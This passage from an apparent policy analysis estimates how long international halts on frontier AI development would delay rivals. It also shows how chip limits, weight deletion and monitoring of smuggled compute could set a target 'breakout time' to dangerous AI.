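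All three estimates are too low if spillovers end when the halt begins, and the fixed-compute estimate is too high if participants keep publishing algorithms.

Researchers who move to the non-participant would shorten the delay. If migration doubled the non-participant's talent and this made its research 1.4 times faster, the fixed-compute estimate would fall from 98 months to 76 with scattered compute, and from 16 to 10 with pooled compute. This probably overstates the effect of migration, especially if AI agents do most of the research.

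Non-participants may also spend more because of the halt, which again makes the estimates too high. One reader who wanted legal limits on sharing AI research conceded to the AI Futures Project that American secrecy would encourage foreign governments to invest more in their own AI research. A government that felt threatened might also pool its country's compute. In the simulation of attacks, the country under attack gives nine-tenths of its surviving compute to its leading company, which uses all of it for research. This almost cancels the effect of a combined attack on data centres and chip factories. After some weaker attacks, the leading company ends up with more compute than it would have had in peacetime. A halt by rivals would provoke a government much less than an attack, but it would also leave all of the country's chips intact.

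The non-participant might instead join the halt, which would make the delay longer. One reader of *AI 2040: Plan A* thought that governments willing to dismantle the chip industry would be too afraid of AI to attempt a secret project. Another replied that each side would still gain power by having better AI than its rival, so fear of AI would lead them to agree on a stricter limit and then break it. The first answered that countries sometimes honour their commitments even when cheating would benefit them. Participants might also leave the halt. If one discovers that a rival is still developing frontier AI and doubts that anyone can stop that work, it may resume its own, and most of the delay would disappear.

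These reactions change which estimate applies, so averaging the estimates would be misleading. If compute is equally likely to be scattered or pooled, the two fixed-compute estimates average 57 months, but neither case would produce that delay.

### Choosing limits to give a target breakout time

A proposal published in September 2026, shortly before a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, would use such models in reverse. It starts with the amount of time governments want and works back to the limits on capabilities and chips that would provide it. The term "breakout time" comes from nuclear policy. The 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year from having a bomb, so that other governments would have time to respond if it broke the rules.

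For AI, breakout time would be the time a skilled and well-funded team needs to get from the best permitted models to gravely dangerous ones, which the proposal defines as AI that can improve itself without human help or enable attacks with biological weapons. It recommends keeping the estimated breakout time to at least two to three years. The true time could be much shorter than the estimate, and human institutions react slowly, so this margin is meant to give confidence of having at least one year.

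Other proposals set fixed limits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of its draft treaty describes a ban on training runs above 10^24 operations and on further training of existing models above 10^23. The treaty would cover any cluster with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips. Inspectors can check such numbers directly, whereas a breakout time depends on a model of AI progress. But a fixed limit protects less as algorithms improve, unless someone revises it.

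In terms of the fixed-compute model,

breakout time = N × T

where T is the time a leading laboratory would need to get from the permitted capabilities to the dangerous ones. A regulator who knows T can work out the N that gives the desired breakout time, and then the compute ratio that gives this N. The next table does this for a three-year target and a two-year one. It takes OpenAI's research compute at the end of 2025, about 870,000 H100-equivalents, as the leader's. The largest laboratories have more now, which would raise every limit in proportion.

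| Time the leader would need (T) | Chip limit for a breakout time of 2 years | Chip limit for 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 146,000 | 87,000 |
| 12 months | 357,000 | 212,000 |
| 24 months | 870,000 | 517,000 |

The proposal estimates that fully autonomous self-improvement is only one to two years away at the current pace. The two ways to lengthen the breakout time are to limit chips and to make everyone start from weaker models. The proposal therefore suggests deleting the weights (learned numbers) that make up models such as GPT-6, OpenAI's model from September 2026, so that a violator would have to train a replacement first.

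Deleting weights can push a violator's starting point back only as far as the best open-weight models, which are about three to eight months behind the closed ones. If N is 3, each month of the leader's work that the violator has to repeat adds three months to the breakout time, so deletion could add between nine months and two years.

The two kinds of limit can substitute for each other. For example, according to the proposal, permitting GPT-6 might be as safe as permitting an older model, Anthropic's Fable 5.0, with twice as many chips. In the fixed-compute model, halving the chips makes the breakout time 1.7 times longer, so the example is correct if a leading laboratory would need 1.7 times as long to reach dangerous capabilities from Fable 5.0 as from GPT-6.

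The proposal also warns that progress speeds up as AI helps with research, so going from 80% to 100% of the way to dangerous AI takes less time than going from 60% to 80%. In the fixed-compute model, this acceleration shortens T but hardly affects N. Permitting slightly better models can therefore require a much lower chip limit.

Limits would also have to change over time. Astral Codex Ten points out that chips and algorithms improve every year. Once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, it argues, no agreement can rule out cheating. The proposal would let the supervising authority tighten the limits whenever a new method leaks or someone releases a forbidden model. For example, if a leaked method makes training 20% more efficient, the authority would have to cut permitted chips by about a sixth to offset the gain.

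### Whether the models are precise enough

If the authority aims for a breakout time of three years but must guarantee only one, its estimate can be too high by a factor of three. Uncertainty about N accounts for only part of that margin. For example, if T is 12 months and the authority sets the limit at 212,000 H100-equivalents, the breakout time ranges from 26 to 43 months over the published interval for N.

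Uncertainty about T is harder to compensate for, because an error in T changes the breakout time by the same factor. If a leading laboratory needed only four months to reach dangerous capabilities, a violator at the chip limit would need 12 months instead of 36. Nobody has a reliable way to measure T. The two definitions of danger may also give different values of T, and the smaller value determines the limit. The fixed-compute model was built to describe the automation of AI research, so it can't be used to estimate how much additional effective compute an AI system would need to help design a pathogen.

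Hidden chips are an equally serious problem. Even the low end of Epoch AI's estimate for chips smuggled into China, 290,000 H100-equivalents, exceeds the limit of 212,000. If a violator added the median estimate of 660,000 to its permitted chips, it would have about as much research compute as the leader in the calculation, and its breakout time would fall from 36 months to 12. It would be hard to collect so many chips from their present owners unnoticed, but the authority would not know how many the violator had.

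The AI Futures Project's range for what China could hide under a well-run agreement is also wide, and the breakout time at one end is almost eight times that at the other. *Additional research for Plan A* says that members of the group had different intuitions about secret projects and remain very uncertain, but expect further work to improve the analysis considerably.

The nuclear calculation was easier because enriching each kilogram of uranium takes about the same work, and having some enriched uranium does not speed up the production of more. Iran also had no bomb when it signed the agreement, whereas millions of AI chips are already in use and governments do not monitor them well. AI is easier to control in one way, because a single Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and makes only about 60 a year. An authority could therefore limit new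 chips more reliably than it could count existing ones.

The models are better at comparing limits than at predicting how many months each would provide. Across the published interval for N, halving a violator's chips makes its breakout time 1.5 to 1.9 times longer. An authority could use that result to decide how far to tighten a limit after a leak, even without knowing whether the original breakout time was one year or three.
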